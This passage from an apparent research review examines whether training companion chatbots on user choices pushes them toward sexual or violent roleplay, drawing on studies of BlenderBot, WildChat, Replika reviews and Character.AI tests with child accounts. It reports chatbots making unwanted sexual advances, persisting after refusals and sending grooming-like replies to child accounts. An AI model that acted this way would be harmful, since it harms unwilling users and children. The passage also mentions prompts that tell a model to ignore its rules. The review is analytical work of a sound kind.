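Other differences could make the simulation understate the problem. The chatbot began with safety training that discouraged the harmful replies, and it had to discover them by chance. Many roleplay models already write explicit scenes, so users can select for them from the start. Williams and colleagues also expect better training methods to make harmful behaviour more effective.

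### Separating helpful users from hostile ones

Companies may try to solve the problem by removing abusive users from the data. BlenderBot is a useful test of this because its public site attracted a lot of abuse. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By that rule, just over a quarter of the 227,637 conversations they analysed were adversarial. Crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the chatbot's replies in those conversations inappropriate, compared with 0.6% in the rest.

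Most of the hostile users seem to have rated replies sincerely. Crowdworkers agreed that 81% of the replies hostile users liked were good, compared with 92% for other users. Users in adversarial conversations also gave fewer ratings, with a thumbs-up on 1.5% of replies, compared with 2.6% for other users. A hostile minority therefore doesn't automatically have more weight in the ratings, although users who constantly reroll for sexual or extreme content could still have more weight in the reroll data.

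Users marked one reply in a thousand as inappropriate, and crowdworkers judged 46% of those to be good replies. A company that relies on such complaints to offset a drift toward explicit content would have few to use, and many of those would be disputable.

Xu and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot toward replies that a reward model scored highly and away from those it scored poorly. Quality improved, as measured by the reward model. But in the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%, even though the reward model's training data included examples of unsafe text. The researchers suggest that safety was only one of many factors in the reward model's scores, and that some of the replies it scored highly were unsafe.

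Training only against unsafe replies brought the share of safe replies back to just 64.8% and often made the model incoherent. The model had not learned what to say instead. When the researchers also trained it to politely change the subject in unsafe conversations, the share rose above 99%. The model then changed the subject in harmless conversations too, until they trained it not to.

For the full 175-billion-parameter model, the researchers chose training examples using both the reward model and an updated safety classifier, and discarded the approved replies from users who had written unsafe messages. In conversations that began safely, the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4% over three rounds. So repeated training on users' conversations can make a chatbot milder if the company controls which examples count as good.

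The method for finding unreliable users came from Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. It divides the data into parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and uses the classifier to predict the labels in the remaining part. It repeats this for each part. If a user's labels differ from the predictions too often, the method drops all of that user's data. It then drops any remaining labels that differ from the predictions.

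Ju and colleagues tested ways of removing unreliable labels on a small task, telling safe text from unsafe text, with half of the labels coming from unreliable users. Ordinary training had an error rate of 31%, compared with 4% when all users were reliable. Removing individual suspicious labels reduced the error to 19%, removing whole users reduced it to 23%, and doing both reduced it to 12%. A simpler check on real BlenderBot messages also worked better when it took the user's other messages into account. But no method helped with users who sent only unsafe text and labeled all of it safe. The study didn't cover repeated rounds.

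Seekers pose a different problem because their choices are sincere. If a seeker keeps every explicit reply and most other users don't, her labels will disagree with the classifier's predictions, and the method will drop her. This would reduce the influence of a minority who reroll heavily, much as equal weighting does. But if seekers supply most of the data, the classifier learns their taste, and the method may drop the people who came for a murder mystery. A company therefore has to decide whose taste the model should follow before it uses an algorithm that filters users by disagreement.

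### Reward models and sexual images

Researchers testing text models rarely check whether a reward model prefers a sexual reply to an equally good mild one. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) simulates incomplete user feedback, trains reward models on it and uses them to fine-tune chat models. It then runs safety benchmarks, one of which includes sexual content and violence among many other harmful topics. Such benchmarks do not reliably show whether a character will turn an innocent scene into a sexual one.

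Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with images in *Bias at the End of the Score*. They gave image generators neutral prompts, such as one for a photo of a woman holding a phone, then repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which the generator builds a picture to raise a reward model's score. The generator's weights stayed fixed, so the experiment shows which images the reward model scores highly, not how training would change the generator. It is indirect evidence about text.

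The largest shift came from PickScore, a reward model trained on the choices of anonymous web app users who typed prompts and picked the image they preferred. Raising its score increased the share of images that a classifier marked as at least slightly sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The images also showed more bare skin, although the prompts hadn't asked for it.

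Of the reward models compared, PickScore has the training data most like rerolls, because ordinary users were choosing among outputs for their own prompts. ImageReward learned from annotators who also rated whether images were harmless. This fits the idea that users' choices favour sexual content more than annotators' judgements do. But the reward models differ in other ways, and an earlier audit found child sexual abuse material in PickScore's data, so at least some of the app's users were seeking sexual images. PickScore may have learned those users' preferences and applied them to non-sexual prompts, such as a request for a photo of someone with a phone.

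Rewards can also reduce sexual content in images. *Focus-N-Fix* (2025) used classifiers for sexual and violent content as rewards to fine-tune an image generator to change only the parts of a picture that the classifiers flagged. In some of the paper's examples, the fine-tuned generator produced less unrequested sexual or violent content.

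## What chat logs show about who asks for explicit content

Experiments on reward models show how training responds to users' tastes, but researchers need records of real conversations to find out how common a taste for sexual or violent roleplay is and whether a few heavy users account for most of it. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected such records by building their own roleplay site.

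### A week of roleplay with 102 people

Deng and colleagues copied 500 popular Character.AI characters and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play them. For a week, 102 Australian adults who had used such apps before chatted with the characters for about ten minutes a day in return for a gift card. This produced 17,305 exchanges, each consisting of a user's message and the reply. OpenAI's moderation tool, a classifier for harmful text, sorted the exchanges into five categories, and two of the researchers checked the ones it flagged.

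Violence accounted for 9.6% of exchanges, harassment for 6.7% and self-harm for 0.4%. Eight exchanges were hateful, and only 23, or about one in 750, were sexual.

The sexual figure is probably so low partly because the model refused sexual content. In one published exchange, a participant made a crude pass at a character, who turned it down with a joke, and the participant's mood rating dropped from 5 to 3. The model rarely refused violence. When a participant described cutting an enemy to pieces, the character encouraged them. Participants also knew that a university was storing their chats, and a mood survey kept interrupting them, which probably discouraged erotic writing.

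The violence figure also calls for some caution, because the published examples feature a sorcerer villain, a drug lord and a Spider-Man, and people who pick such characters presumably expect some violence. The harassment label seems too broad as well, since in one flagged exchange a participant and Spider-Man simply agree that "fat cats" is a good name for people at the top.

Deng and colleagues grouped participants by depression, loneliness and anxiety. The 57 people who scored low on all three wrote 53% of the exchanges but 75% of the violent ones and 80% of those flagged as harassment, so violent play didn't come mainly from distressed users. But these are group totals, and a few people among the 57 who especially liked violent play could account for the whole difference.

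Each character was a mentor, supportive friend, antagonist or romantic companion. Deng and colleagues compared these roles only on users' moods, so it remains unknown whether antagonists drew more violent content or romantic companions drew more sexual content.

### Who moves first

The labels in *Beyond Her* apply to a whole exchange, so they don't show whether the user or the character introduced the harmful content. Deng and colleagues also interviewed 16 users of roleplay apps. One man said he had repeatedly started sexual conversations, while another said characters had become suggestive when he wasn't looking for that. A woman who had come to vent said a harsh character matched her tone and the exchange grew steadily more hostile.

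We can learn little from when flagged exchanges occurred. On an average day, the first came 13% to 46% of the way through a participant's chat, and the last came 51% to 93% of the way through. Deng and colleagues infer from this that risky content tends to emerge after a relationship has built up, but a few flags scattered at random would produce much the same pattern. With three random flags, the first would fall a quarter of the way through on average, and the last three quarters of the way through.

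On Character.AI, a character opens the chat with a greeting that its creator wrote. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found that the boyfriend and husband characters range from supportive to jealous to abusive. If a jealous husband's greeting describes him blocking the door, the character starts the confrontation in the log, even though the user chose him and someone else wrote the greeting.

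Users also differ in how directly they ask. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) describes people who talked to Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. Some opened with explicit demands. Others began with "let's cuddle" and built a relationship, sometimes going as far as choosing wedding rings. If a user who starts gradually wants a sexual scene and the character writes the first explicit line, a researcher who looks only for that line will blame the model.

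Platforms can also wrongly blame users for content the model introduced. Latitude banned some AI Dungeon players under OpenAI's content policy, then admitted in *OpenAI and Filters* that many players "weren't even at fault for the offending content". Players had discovered unsafe text in the data Latitude used to fine-tune the model.

### WildChat and its heaviest users

WildChat is a much larger log. The Allen Institute for AI offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through the website Hugging Face from April 2023 to May 2024, and users agreed to let it publish their chats. Users didn't need an account, which may have attracted people who wanted to see what they could get the models to write. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of people using Microsoft's Bing Copilot, calls WildChat's population "extremely unusual", with too many heavy users and a lot of traffic that looks more like a program's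 requests than conversation.

Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, analysed the 573,453 English conversations. After setting aside some that were clearly not fiction, they had an OpenAI model read the first three exchanges of each and label requests for fiction, fan fiction and sexually explicit material. They also labelled 300 conversations by hand. In that sample, they agreed with the model on 84% of the conversations it labelled explicit, and the model caught 69% of those they labelled explicit.

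The model labeled 34% of conversations as requests for fiction and 10% as requests for explicit material. Nine in ten of the explicit requests were also labeled as fiction. Correcting for the model's errors would raise the explicit share to about 12%, though 300 conversations are too few for a precise correction. Both estimates of the explicit share leave out chats that became explicit only after the third exchange.

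*WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the log, used OpenAI's moderation tool, as Deng and colleagues did, and reports rates of 5.93% for sexual text and 0.79% for violence. Sexual text was more than seven times as common as violence in WildChat, whereas violence was 72 times as common as sex in *Beyond Her*. The tool may have changed between the two studies, but probably not enough to explain the difference. More likely, it comes from the users, the characters and how readily the models complied. WildChat's users sometimes asked for explicit stories outright, by pasting in long ready-made prompts that ordered the model to ignore its rules and write them.

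Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced over 80% of the fiction conversations, on average about 200 times as many per person as the other 98%. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction in the whole log fell from 34% to 7.1%.

Those figures cover all fiction, but they also imply a minimum for the top 2% of users' share of explicit fiction. The other 98% produced at most 39,000 fiction conversations. Even if all of those had been explicit, the top 2% would have produced 13,000 of the 52,000 explicit ones, or 25%. If the same proportion of each group's fiction conversations were explicit, the top 2% would have produced at least 80% of the explicit ones. A group this active could easily pass the threshold at which a minority can shift a model's behavior, but only if its members prefer explicit replies, and nobody has shown that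 they do.

The number of users is an estimate, because WildChat identifies people only by scrambled internet addresses. Gupta and colleagues merged addresses in the same state that had sent similar prompts, which could count several strangers who pasted the same popular prompt as one heavy user. Explicit requests may be especially prone to this error, because people share prompts for getting around a model's rules.

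The other large public log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has a different bias. Gupta and colleagues note that its conversations come from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, and that the game-like setting probably changes what users ask.

### Repeated requests

Heavy users also repeated themselves more. Gupta and colleagues sorted each user's opening prompts into groups of near-duplicates and calculated a repetition rate:

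repetition rate = 1 − (number of groups / number of fiction conversations)

Someone who starts ten conversations with variations on three prompts has a rate of 70%. The average was 42% among people with at least two fiction conversations, 69% among the 88 most active of them, and 85% among the ten most active. Part of this rise comes from the formula, which limits the rate to 50% for a person with two conversations and 99.9% for someone with a thousand.

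The most active person started nearly the same fan-fiction scene thousands of times over several months. Gupta and colleagues compare this to rerolling because the user would resend one prompt many times and then usually revise it, often by adding part of a reply. They think many repeaters simply enjoy reading another version of a favourite story, even though the pattern looks like someone discarding versions until a good one turns up. If they are right, a company that treated every repeat as a rejection would train its model away from replies that people liked.

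The paper doesn't report whether people repeated explicit requests more often than other requests, but anyone could check using the released fiction conversations and their labels. That would be one of the more direct tests of whether people who seek explicit content reroll more, at least among users of a general assistant.

### Donated chats and surveys

The best evidence from a roleplay app comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. For an extra $20, 237 of them donated chats, totalling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. Language models summarised the chats and sorted them by theme. Donors chose which chats to share, so the most embarrassing ones may be missing.

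Romantic or intimate roleplay appeared in 68.0% of sessions, and "risky and dark" roleplay, meaning illicit or taboo scenarios, in 30.7%. It isn't clear whether these percentages cover all sessions or only those related to companionship. Either way, romantic roleplay is too common to come from only a small minority of users. Even among donors who said they mainly used the app for entertainment, 79% had it in their chats.

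The 68% figure for romance can't be compared with the one in 750 exchanges from *Beyond Her*, because much romance isn't explicit and the 68% counts whole sessions, which averaged about 100 messages. If each message independently had a 1% chance of being romantic, 63% of 100-message sessions would contain at least one romantic message. The 68% figure is therefore compatible with a low rate per message.

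An older collection, *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023), has more messages but a narrower group of donors. It contains over a million messages from 26,000 Character.AI sessions, donated by roleplay enthusiasts. People who care enough about roleplay to donate their chats probably resemble the app's heaviest users more than its typical ones. The chats also contain only replies that passed the app's filter, so a low share of explicit replies wouldn't show that few donors wanted them.

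IBTimes UK's *AI 'Dirty Talk' Is the New Dating Trend?* reports several surveys, which count people instead of messages. In France, 8% of about 2,600 adults had had an erotic conversation with an AI. In a German study of 2,658 adults, 31.6% had used AI for some form of sexual activity in the past year, a much broader category than erotic conversation. The British figures are more relevant here because they concern AI companions. Among people aged 18 to 24, 79% had used an AI companion and 9% reported intimate or sexual interactions with one. If both percentages refer to everyone surveyed, about one in nine companion users reported such interactions, though others may not have admitted to them.

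Public discussion is a poorer guide than chat logs to who asks for explicit content. In *Me and My Bot* (2026), fewer than 8% of Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots were mainly about sexual roleplay, while companionship and romance were each the main topic of about six times as many. The researchers gave each post one topic, so a post about a companion that mentioned sex in passing counted as companionship. Some of the forums ban explicit material, and people may not want to discuss it with strangers. According to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), people who complain about sexual content mostly want more of it.

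### Leaked logs

Leaked chats avoid the self-selection in donated chats, because nobody chose to be included. But they expose people who never agreed to it, so only aggregate findings from them are fit to use, and there are few of those.

The best-known case is AI Dungeon's breach of April 2021. *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021), written by the person who found the flaw, explains that the flaw let anyone read unpublished adventures in bulk, at about 1,000 requests a minute. AI Dungeon's *2021 API Vulnerability* dates the access to 15–19 April. The person who discovered the flaw later deleted the private data.

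Vice's *Text adventure game community in chaos over moderators reading their erotica* quotes the finder's conclusion that getting this data would be like hacking an adult website. That suggests the data contained a great deal of sexual content, but it's one person's description. Latitude declined to give its own figures for a WIRED article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

Even an exact share of sexual adventures would be hard to interpret. According to the WIRED article, players could remove the model's unwanted suggestions from a story, so a saved adventure contains the text they kept and may look quite different from what the model wrote. The model's training data also included unsafe text, so a sexual story could reflect the player's taste, the training data or both.

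More recently, the security firm UpGuard found roleplay chatbots leaking conversations through badly configured servers. It collected 24 hours of chats, which were highly explicit and included scenarios of child sexual abuse, according to Neowin's *AI fantasy chatbots leak explicit user data, including child sexual abuse messages*. The chatbots ran on llama.cpp, free software for running open models, which people may well choose to avoid an app's filter. The leak contained no personal identifiers, so we can't tell from it whether the explicit chats came from many people or a few.

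### Does one person want stronger material over time?

To find out whether people's requests escalate, a researcher would have to follow the same people for months and measure how strong each request was. Deng and colleagues followed people for only a week. In that time, violence fell from about 11.6% to 8.8% of exchanges and harassment from 8.0% to 3.8%, so the average participant didn't escalate, though a few might have while the others lost interest. Sexual content showed no significant trend, but it appeared in only 23 exchanges, too few to show a trend in either direction.

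*Adopt ≠ Adapt* tracks how the activity, language and tasks of about 12,000 randomly chosen Bing Copilot users change over six months. It then repeats the analysis on WildChat, which covers more than a year, treating each hashed IP address as one person. The same method could be used to study escalation in WildChat by scoring how explicit each request is.

The evidence on escalation so far consists of individual cases. The user who started one scene thousands of times seems to have wanted more of the same rather than stronger content. Another heavy WildChat user had more than 900 conversations over 11 months, moving between time-travel stories, fake news articles and fan fiction, but kept returning to the same characters. Gupta and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate repetition, so we can't tell from them how common escalation is. Their most active user had a habit of adding part of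 a reply to the next prompt. This could also produce escalation if the user added the most intense part each time, because every new story would start from a stronger point than the last, even in a new chat.

Some people do describe losing control. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries by people discussing addictive chatbot use, and multiple cases involved sexual content. Tolerance is a standard component of addiction, but someone who needs more hours of roleplay to get the same effect doesn't necessarily need more extreme roleplay. The researchers searched specifically for posts about addiction, so their sample can't show how many users have this problem.

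In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who had used Character.AI for longer also used it more intensively, but the survey didn't measure whether their chats had become more explicit. It also compared different people at one point in time. Those who lost interest had already left, so long-term users would appear to use it more intensively even if nobody's use had changed.

Pornography is the obvious comparison, but whether its users progress to more extreme material is disputed. They should look for something stronger if they get used to what they watch, but keep returning to the same kind of thing if their tastes are stable. Gupta and colleagues compare AI fiction with pornography because both offer immediate, repetitive and very specific gratification, but they make no claims about the effects of long-term use. They also cite Karl Berglund's research on audiobooks, in which one listener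 played the same crime trilogy over and over, for more than five hours a day on average.

The comparison also fails because a roleplay model helps write the material. Unlike a pornographic film, which is the same for every viewer, a model continues from whatever the user kept earlier, and the company may retrain it from one month to the next. A person's chats could therefore become more explicit over a year even if her taste hadn't changed.

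A company could separate these causes by comparing long-term users with people who joined recently. If both groups' new chats are equally explicit in similar scenes, the model has probably changed. If only the long-term users' chats have become more explicit, either their tastes have changed or the people with milder tastes have left. To rule out the effect of people leaving, the company would have to follow the same individuals and look at what they ask for as well as what the model writes.

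### Why a general assistant's figures don't carry over

Companies that run general assistants have far more data than any of these researchers. But Gupta and colleagues point out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, perhaps because it's counted under a broader category such as content creation.

Even an accurate and very low figure for assistants would be weak evidence about a companion app. People use assistants for homework, emails and code, so roleplay of any kind is a small share of the total. In WildChat, explicit material makes up 10% of all conversations but 27% of fiction, with the same users and models.

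Assistants also tend to refuse sexual requests, so people who want explicit stories have a reason to go elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues name RedQuill and My Spicy Vanilla, two services that advertise erotic stories without filters. When these users leave, the assistant's figure falls and the other services' figures rise, even if total demand stays the same. *Beyond Her* suggests that refusals can keep the figure low even on a roleplay site, since its participants talked to popular Character.AI characters but produced only 23 sexual exchanges.

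### Why frequency doesn't show preference

A perfect count of explicit replies on a roleplay app still wouldn't show which way training on users' choices would push the model. Suppose that explicit replies make up 20% of the replies that users keep. With invented keep rates, at least three different situations could produce that figure:

| Explicit share of what the model writes | Explicit replies kept | Mild replies kept | Explicit share of kept replies | After training on kept replies |
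|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 40% | 20% | Rises |
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% | Stays the same |
| 33% | 40% | 80% | 20% | Falls |

In the last row, the chats contain plenty of explicit text because the model writes so much of it, even though users reroll it more often than mild text. Telling the three apart requires the discarded replies as well as the finished chats.

Someone who asks for an explicit story wants one in that conversation, but the request doesn't show which reply she would choose in a scene that could either turn sexual or stay mild. A person who writes erotica one day may not want her murder mystery to turn sexual the next. The useful evidence would be her choice between an explicit and a mild reply to the same message in these ambiguous scenes.

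Chatbot Arena asks people to choose between replies from different models, so an explicit reply might be chosen because its model writes better. The people choosing also know they are judging chatbots, which is quite different from being absorbed in a story.

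## What users and testers report about escalation and filters

Complaints and staged tests are better evidence than chat logs of whether users welcomed what a character wrote, because logs rarely show this. But complaints and tests are poor evidence of how often unwelcome replies occur, since few users write reviews or forum posts, and many who do are annoyed about something.

### Unwanted advances on Replika

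Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from the American Google Play store, posted between September 2017 and October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and used software to keep only negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 then flagged 1,040 as complaints about unwelcome sexual behaviour by the chatbot. Human annotators rejected 240 of those, leaving 800, or about one in 193 of the reviews collected.

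Two researchers developed a list of codes and practised on samples until they agreed well. One annotator then coded the remaining reviews. A review could have more than one code:

| What the review describes | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to say | 317 | 39.6% |
| The chatbot persists despite objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| It sends or requests unwanted photos | 106 | 13.2% |
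| Its advances lead to an offer to subscribe | 93 | 11.6% |
| Downvotes, commands to stop or relationship settings fail | 85 | 10.6% |
| It becomes sexual very early | 79 | 9.9% |
| A roleplay scene becomes uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |

Many of these users had clearly not asked for sexual replies. Some had said "no" several times or mentioned a partner, and one had chosen the "brother" setting to avoid flirting. Even some people who had paid for the "romantic partner" setting found the chatbot too sexual.

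The reviews are less useful for learning how the advances began. Namvarpour and colleagues excluded reviews longer than 68 tokens (roughly 50 words) to save money on the automated coding. Those longer reviews were probably the most likely to describe what the user had typed before the chatbot's advance.

Some reviewers had repeatedly downvoted the advances and seen no change. They would see this if Replika didn't train on ratings at all, but they would see the same if it trained on ratings pooled across users, because one person's downvotes would then hardly affect anyone's replies, including their own.

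### Too much or too little

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* examines 2,078 posts from Reddit forums used by people who chat on Character.AI. Three researchers coded the posts by theme but didn't count how many mentioned each one, because they wanted to capture the range of users' experiences. The sample leans toward heavy users, because 830 of the posts came from a forum about chatbot addiction or from searches for "addiction".

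A small group of users were annoyed or distressed by how easily characters turned a conversation romantic or sexual. One had complimented a character once, and the character immediately proposed marriage. Others complained about flirting in scenes between parents and children. But the researchers found complaints about the filter being too restrictive "far more common". Users said it interrupted replies halfway through or blocked kissing and cuddling, and many thought it had made characters less creative.

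Users' complaints depend on an app's rules as well as their own tastes. Suppose 30 of an app's 100 users want no sexual replies, 30 want plenty, and 40 don't mind. Under a strict filter, the 30 who want plenty have reason to complain. If the app promotes erotic features, the 30 who want none do. Character.AI forbids pornography, while Replika was still advertising flirting and provocative selfies in the summer of 2024. The two apps could therefore attract opposite complaints even if their users had the same tastes.

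The studies also looked for different things. Namvarpour and colleagues searched only for harassment, so their 800 reviews wouldn't include one asking for more erotic roleplay.

Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) covered both apps in *Technically Love*. They began with 1.38 million Reddit posts and kept the 3,292 in which the author described their own romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot. These came from 2,817 people and date from July 2017 to August 2025. Five forums about Replika or Character.AI supplied 93.6% of the posts.

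Software sorted the posts into topics by the similarity of their text. Three reviewers then read a sample from each topic, named it and combined related topics into groups:

- technical problems: 1,022 posts, or 31.0%
- platform rules, including filters: 847 posts, or 25.7%
- risky or undesired behaviour by the chatbot: 665 posts, or 20.2%
- users' own behaviour and its consequences: 558 posts, or 17.0%
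- happy relationships: 200 posts, or 6.1%

The 665 posts about undesired behaviour include complaints about forgetful, incoherent or seemingly conscious chatbots, and Chang and colleagues don't count sexual advances separately. Many posters reported unsolicited or exaggerated advances, but others complained that their chatbot had lost interest in sex, and few thought the level of sexual behaviour was right.

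Chang and colleagues' selection rule also excluded many of the people most likely to object to an advance. A user who wanted a murder mystery and got a love scene wouldn't describe this as a relationship, so their post would probably not be in the sample.

The odds that a post was about undesired behaviour fell by 41% a year, while the odds that it was about platform rules rose by 36%. The fall is only weak evidence against the idea that training on users' choices made advances steadily more common. Complaints about behaviour could have become a smaller share of posts just because complaints about filters increased. The mix of apps changed too, since the only posts from 2017 are about Replika. A model could also have become more explicit while a stricter filter hid the change.

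### Tests with child accounts

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* reports tests of Character.AI in which adult researchers posed as five children aged 12 to 15. The advocacy group ran the tests with another organisation, Heat Initiative. The testers told each character the child's age and talked to 50 characters for about 50 hours in total. They logged 669 harmful replies:

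- 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation.
- 173 involved emotional manipulation or encouraged addictive use.
- 98 involved violence, self-harm or harm to others.
- 58 posed a risk to mental health.
- 44 were racist or hateful.

That is about one harmful reply every four and a half minutes. The group doesn't give the total number of replies, so the proportion that was harmful is unknown. The categories are also broad. Grooming ranges from sexual activity to excessive praise and cuddling, and a character could be counted under racism for failing to challenge something the tester said. Even so, many of the published replies are plainly unacceptable on a child's account.

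ParentsTogether Action says that sometimes the researchers raised sensitive topics and sometimes the characters did, but it doesn't count how often each happened. In one published chat, an adult teacher character confessed to romantic feelings after the tester had complimented his art. In another, the tester proposed taking the relationship further. When a tester asked a pirate character how the two of them would live after running away, the character suggested odd jobs, then picking pockets, then robbing people with blades. Testers also introduced some of the conversations about guns and prejudice.

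The choice of characters made it more likely that the characters would lead the conversation. The testers first spent 15 minutes with each of the 50 characters, then continued with only the 26 that offered original ideas and could suggest their own topics. About three quarters of the testing time therefore went to characters that had already shown initiative. The list also included an "Enticed Stepsister" and two boyfriends, whose creators presumably wanted romance.

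ParentsTogether Action doesn't mention rerolls. If testers rerolled dull replies, their choices would have pushed the conversations in the same way as any user's. Testers could also influence a chat by playing along, as they mostly did in the published examples. Each time, the model had another romantic or violent exchange to continue. The tests therefore show what a child might see by going along with a character, but are weaker evidence of what would happen to a child who objected.

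The tests took place after Character.AI had introduced safety features for teenagers in December 2024, including limits on what characters could write to them. The filter blocked some replies when a scene became sexual but let through much of the romantic build-up. There was no earlier round of the same test, so it isn't clear whether the 2024 features reduced the number of harmful replies.

In August 2025, Character.AI still relied on users to report their own age. According to *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, the company announced in late October 2025 that it intended to ban under-18s. If the company trains on users' choices, such a ban would also change whose choices it trains on.

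### What happened when filters changed

When a company changes its filter, outsiders can treat the change as a natural experiment and compare complaints before and after. Earlier calculations showed that a new filter immediately changes what users see, even if the model stays the same, so a sudden shift in complaints is weak evidence that the company retrained the model.

Replika offers the longest record. Namvarpour and colleagues tracked the share of each month's reviews that complained of sexual harassment, and combined it with a history of the app:

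- Complaints had appeared since the app's release in 2017.
- In March 2020, Replika began to generate replies with GPT-2, and in June it gained access to the larger GPT-3.
- It stopped using GPT-3 around January 2021. By August it was using its own version of GPT-2, which the company's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said on Reddit it had fine-tuned based on user feedback.
- Around September 2022, Replika's characters began to send selfies, including erotic ones from female characters. Complaints surged.
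- In December 2022, male characters began to send erotic selfies too, and the share of complaints peaked at 2.97%.
- In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data. The company restricted erotic roleplay, and the share of complaints fell sharply.

Kuyda's statement is the best public evidence that Replika trained on some form of user judgement, though she doesn't specify what kind. Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that the switch to this less constrained model may have contributed to the rise in complaints. That is possible, but the biggest surge came a year later and coincided with the selfie feature. A new feature explains a sudden jump better than slow selection over many rounds of training does, though the selfies could have added to a gradual rise caused by training.

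The fall in 2023 is hard to interpret because users angry about new restrictions may well have posted reviews, which would lower the share of harassment complaints even if the number of complaints stayed the same. 404 Media's *No Bot is Themselves Anymore* recalls that the restrictions threw many users into crisis, because characters they had known for months or years began to reject them. If 30 of a month's 1,000 reviews complain of harassment, the share is 3%. If another 2,000 people then post reviews to protest against the loss of erotic roleplay, the share falls to 1%. The number of complaints per active user would be a better measure.

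Character.AI's change in 2024 is less clear, because the company didn't confirm that it had made one. 404 Media reported that many users had noticed a difference within a few days or weeks, and one dated it to around 22 June. Users said that characters repeated stock phrases, had become hard to tell apart and no longer responded to romantic prompts. The change affected violence too, since a fighter from a video game would no longer fight. Many of those complaining said they didn't use the site for erotic roleplay.

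A spokesperson said that the company hadn't made "any major changes" but was always testing small adjustments, and that some users might have encountered a test. This fits with only some users noticing a change. But one user said that characters now remembered only the last message or two. A filter that only blocks replies wouldn't shorten a character's memory, so if she was right, the company had probably changed the model or how much of the conversation it received. Most users would have no way to tell such a change from a stricter filter. Many users in Chang and colleagues' sample likewise blamed their chatbot's shorter or colder replies on censorship or a new model without knowing which was responsible.

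AI Dungeon's 2021 filter provides little evidence about trends in the model's outputs, since Latitude published no rates from before and after the filter was introduced. But the model's fine-tuning data contained unsafe text, so the filter was probably in part a response to a problem that this text had helped cause.

### Are filters needed for unwanted advances?

If unwanted advances came mainly from training on choices that a filter had distorted, they should be rare on apps with weak or no filters.

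Replika is the closest example to an unfiltered app. Harassment complaints peaked while the company was selling erotic features and fell after it restricted them, so unwanted advances can evidently be common without a strict filter. But reviewers described a crude keyword system that reserved sexual topics for paying users, so the app had some filtering.

None of these studies counts unwanted advances on an app with no filter. Even a low count would be hard to interpret, because people frustrated by filters seek out apps that allow erotic roleplay, and they may want advances that would upset someone looking for a therapist. A fair comparison would need users who want an adventure or a friend on both filtered and unfiltered apps.

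The romantic build-up that got past Character.AI's filter doesn't settle the question either. Training under a filter would produce this pattern, because users can only keep what the filter lets through. But a model that had never learned from users would produce it too if the filter removed the explicit end of love scenes and allowed the beginning.

### How much an unasked advance proves

People who receive an unprompted sexual advance from a chatbot often conclude that the model learned it from other users. One Replika reviewer wrote that if the chatbot learned from its conversations, people had turned it into a pervert. Character.AI users quoted in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* made similar guesses about strange sexual interests. These users couldn't observe the training. Kuyda's statement makes their explanation somewhat plausible, but the advance itself is weak evidence for it.

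Suppose that training on users' choices doubles the rate of unsolicited advances from 1% of replies to 2% (both rates are invented). In a chat with 30 replies, the chance of at least one advance is 26% without the training and 45% with it. Someone who thought both cases equally likely, and then received an advance, should now put the probability that the model had this training at 64%.

In a chat with 200 replies, the chance of an advance is 87% without the training and 98% with it. After an advance, the same person should raise their estimate that the model had the training only from 50% to 53%. An advance is weaker evidence of training the longer the user has been chatting, even though a long relationship may make it more upsetting.

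Counting the advances helps, but not much. If a user gets four in 200 replies, exactly the average for the trained model, the probability that the model had the training rises to 69%. To be confident, one would need to count over many chats. Thousands of complaints can't replace that count unless they come with the number of replies that gave no cause for complaint.

Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it ignores other possible causes of the 2% rate. If the company had instead written a romantic sales pitch into the chatbot, the advances might be equally common, and counting them would not show which cause was responsible.

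### Sexual fiction in the training text

Some of the text that language models learn from is erotic or romantic fiction. In such stories, a captain who locks the cabin door and steps closer is more likely to kiss the stowaway than to question her. A model can learn this pattern without any feedback from users.

The material used to fine-tune Chai's early chat model included erotica, making Chai another documented case besides AI Dungeon. Character.AI's use of such material is only suspected. One user guessed from the coercive tone of some scenes that its model had trained on fan fiction in which a character's consent is doubtful.

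If training text is the cause, the advances should already appear in the first version of a model, before the company has collected any user choices. User reports can't show whether they do, because most people never talk to that version without a character description or a filter. A researcher could test this by comparing an open model before and after a company fine-tunes it.

### Descriptions written by other users

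*Caught in a Mafia Romance* collected 5.8 million character descriptions from Character.AI and analysed two samples, one of 1,468 highly popular characters and one of 1,000 chosen at random. The coders agreed closely on the labels, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the description establishes | Popular characters | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
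| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| An obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

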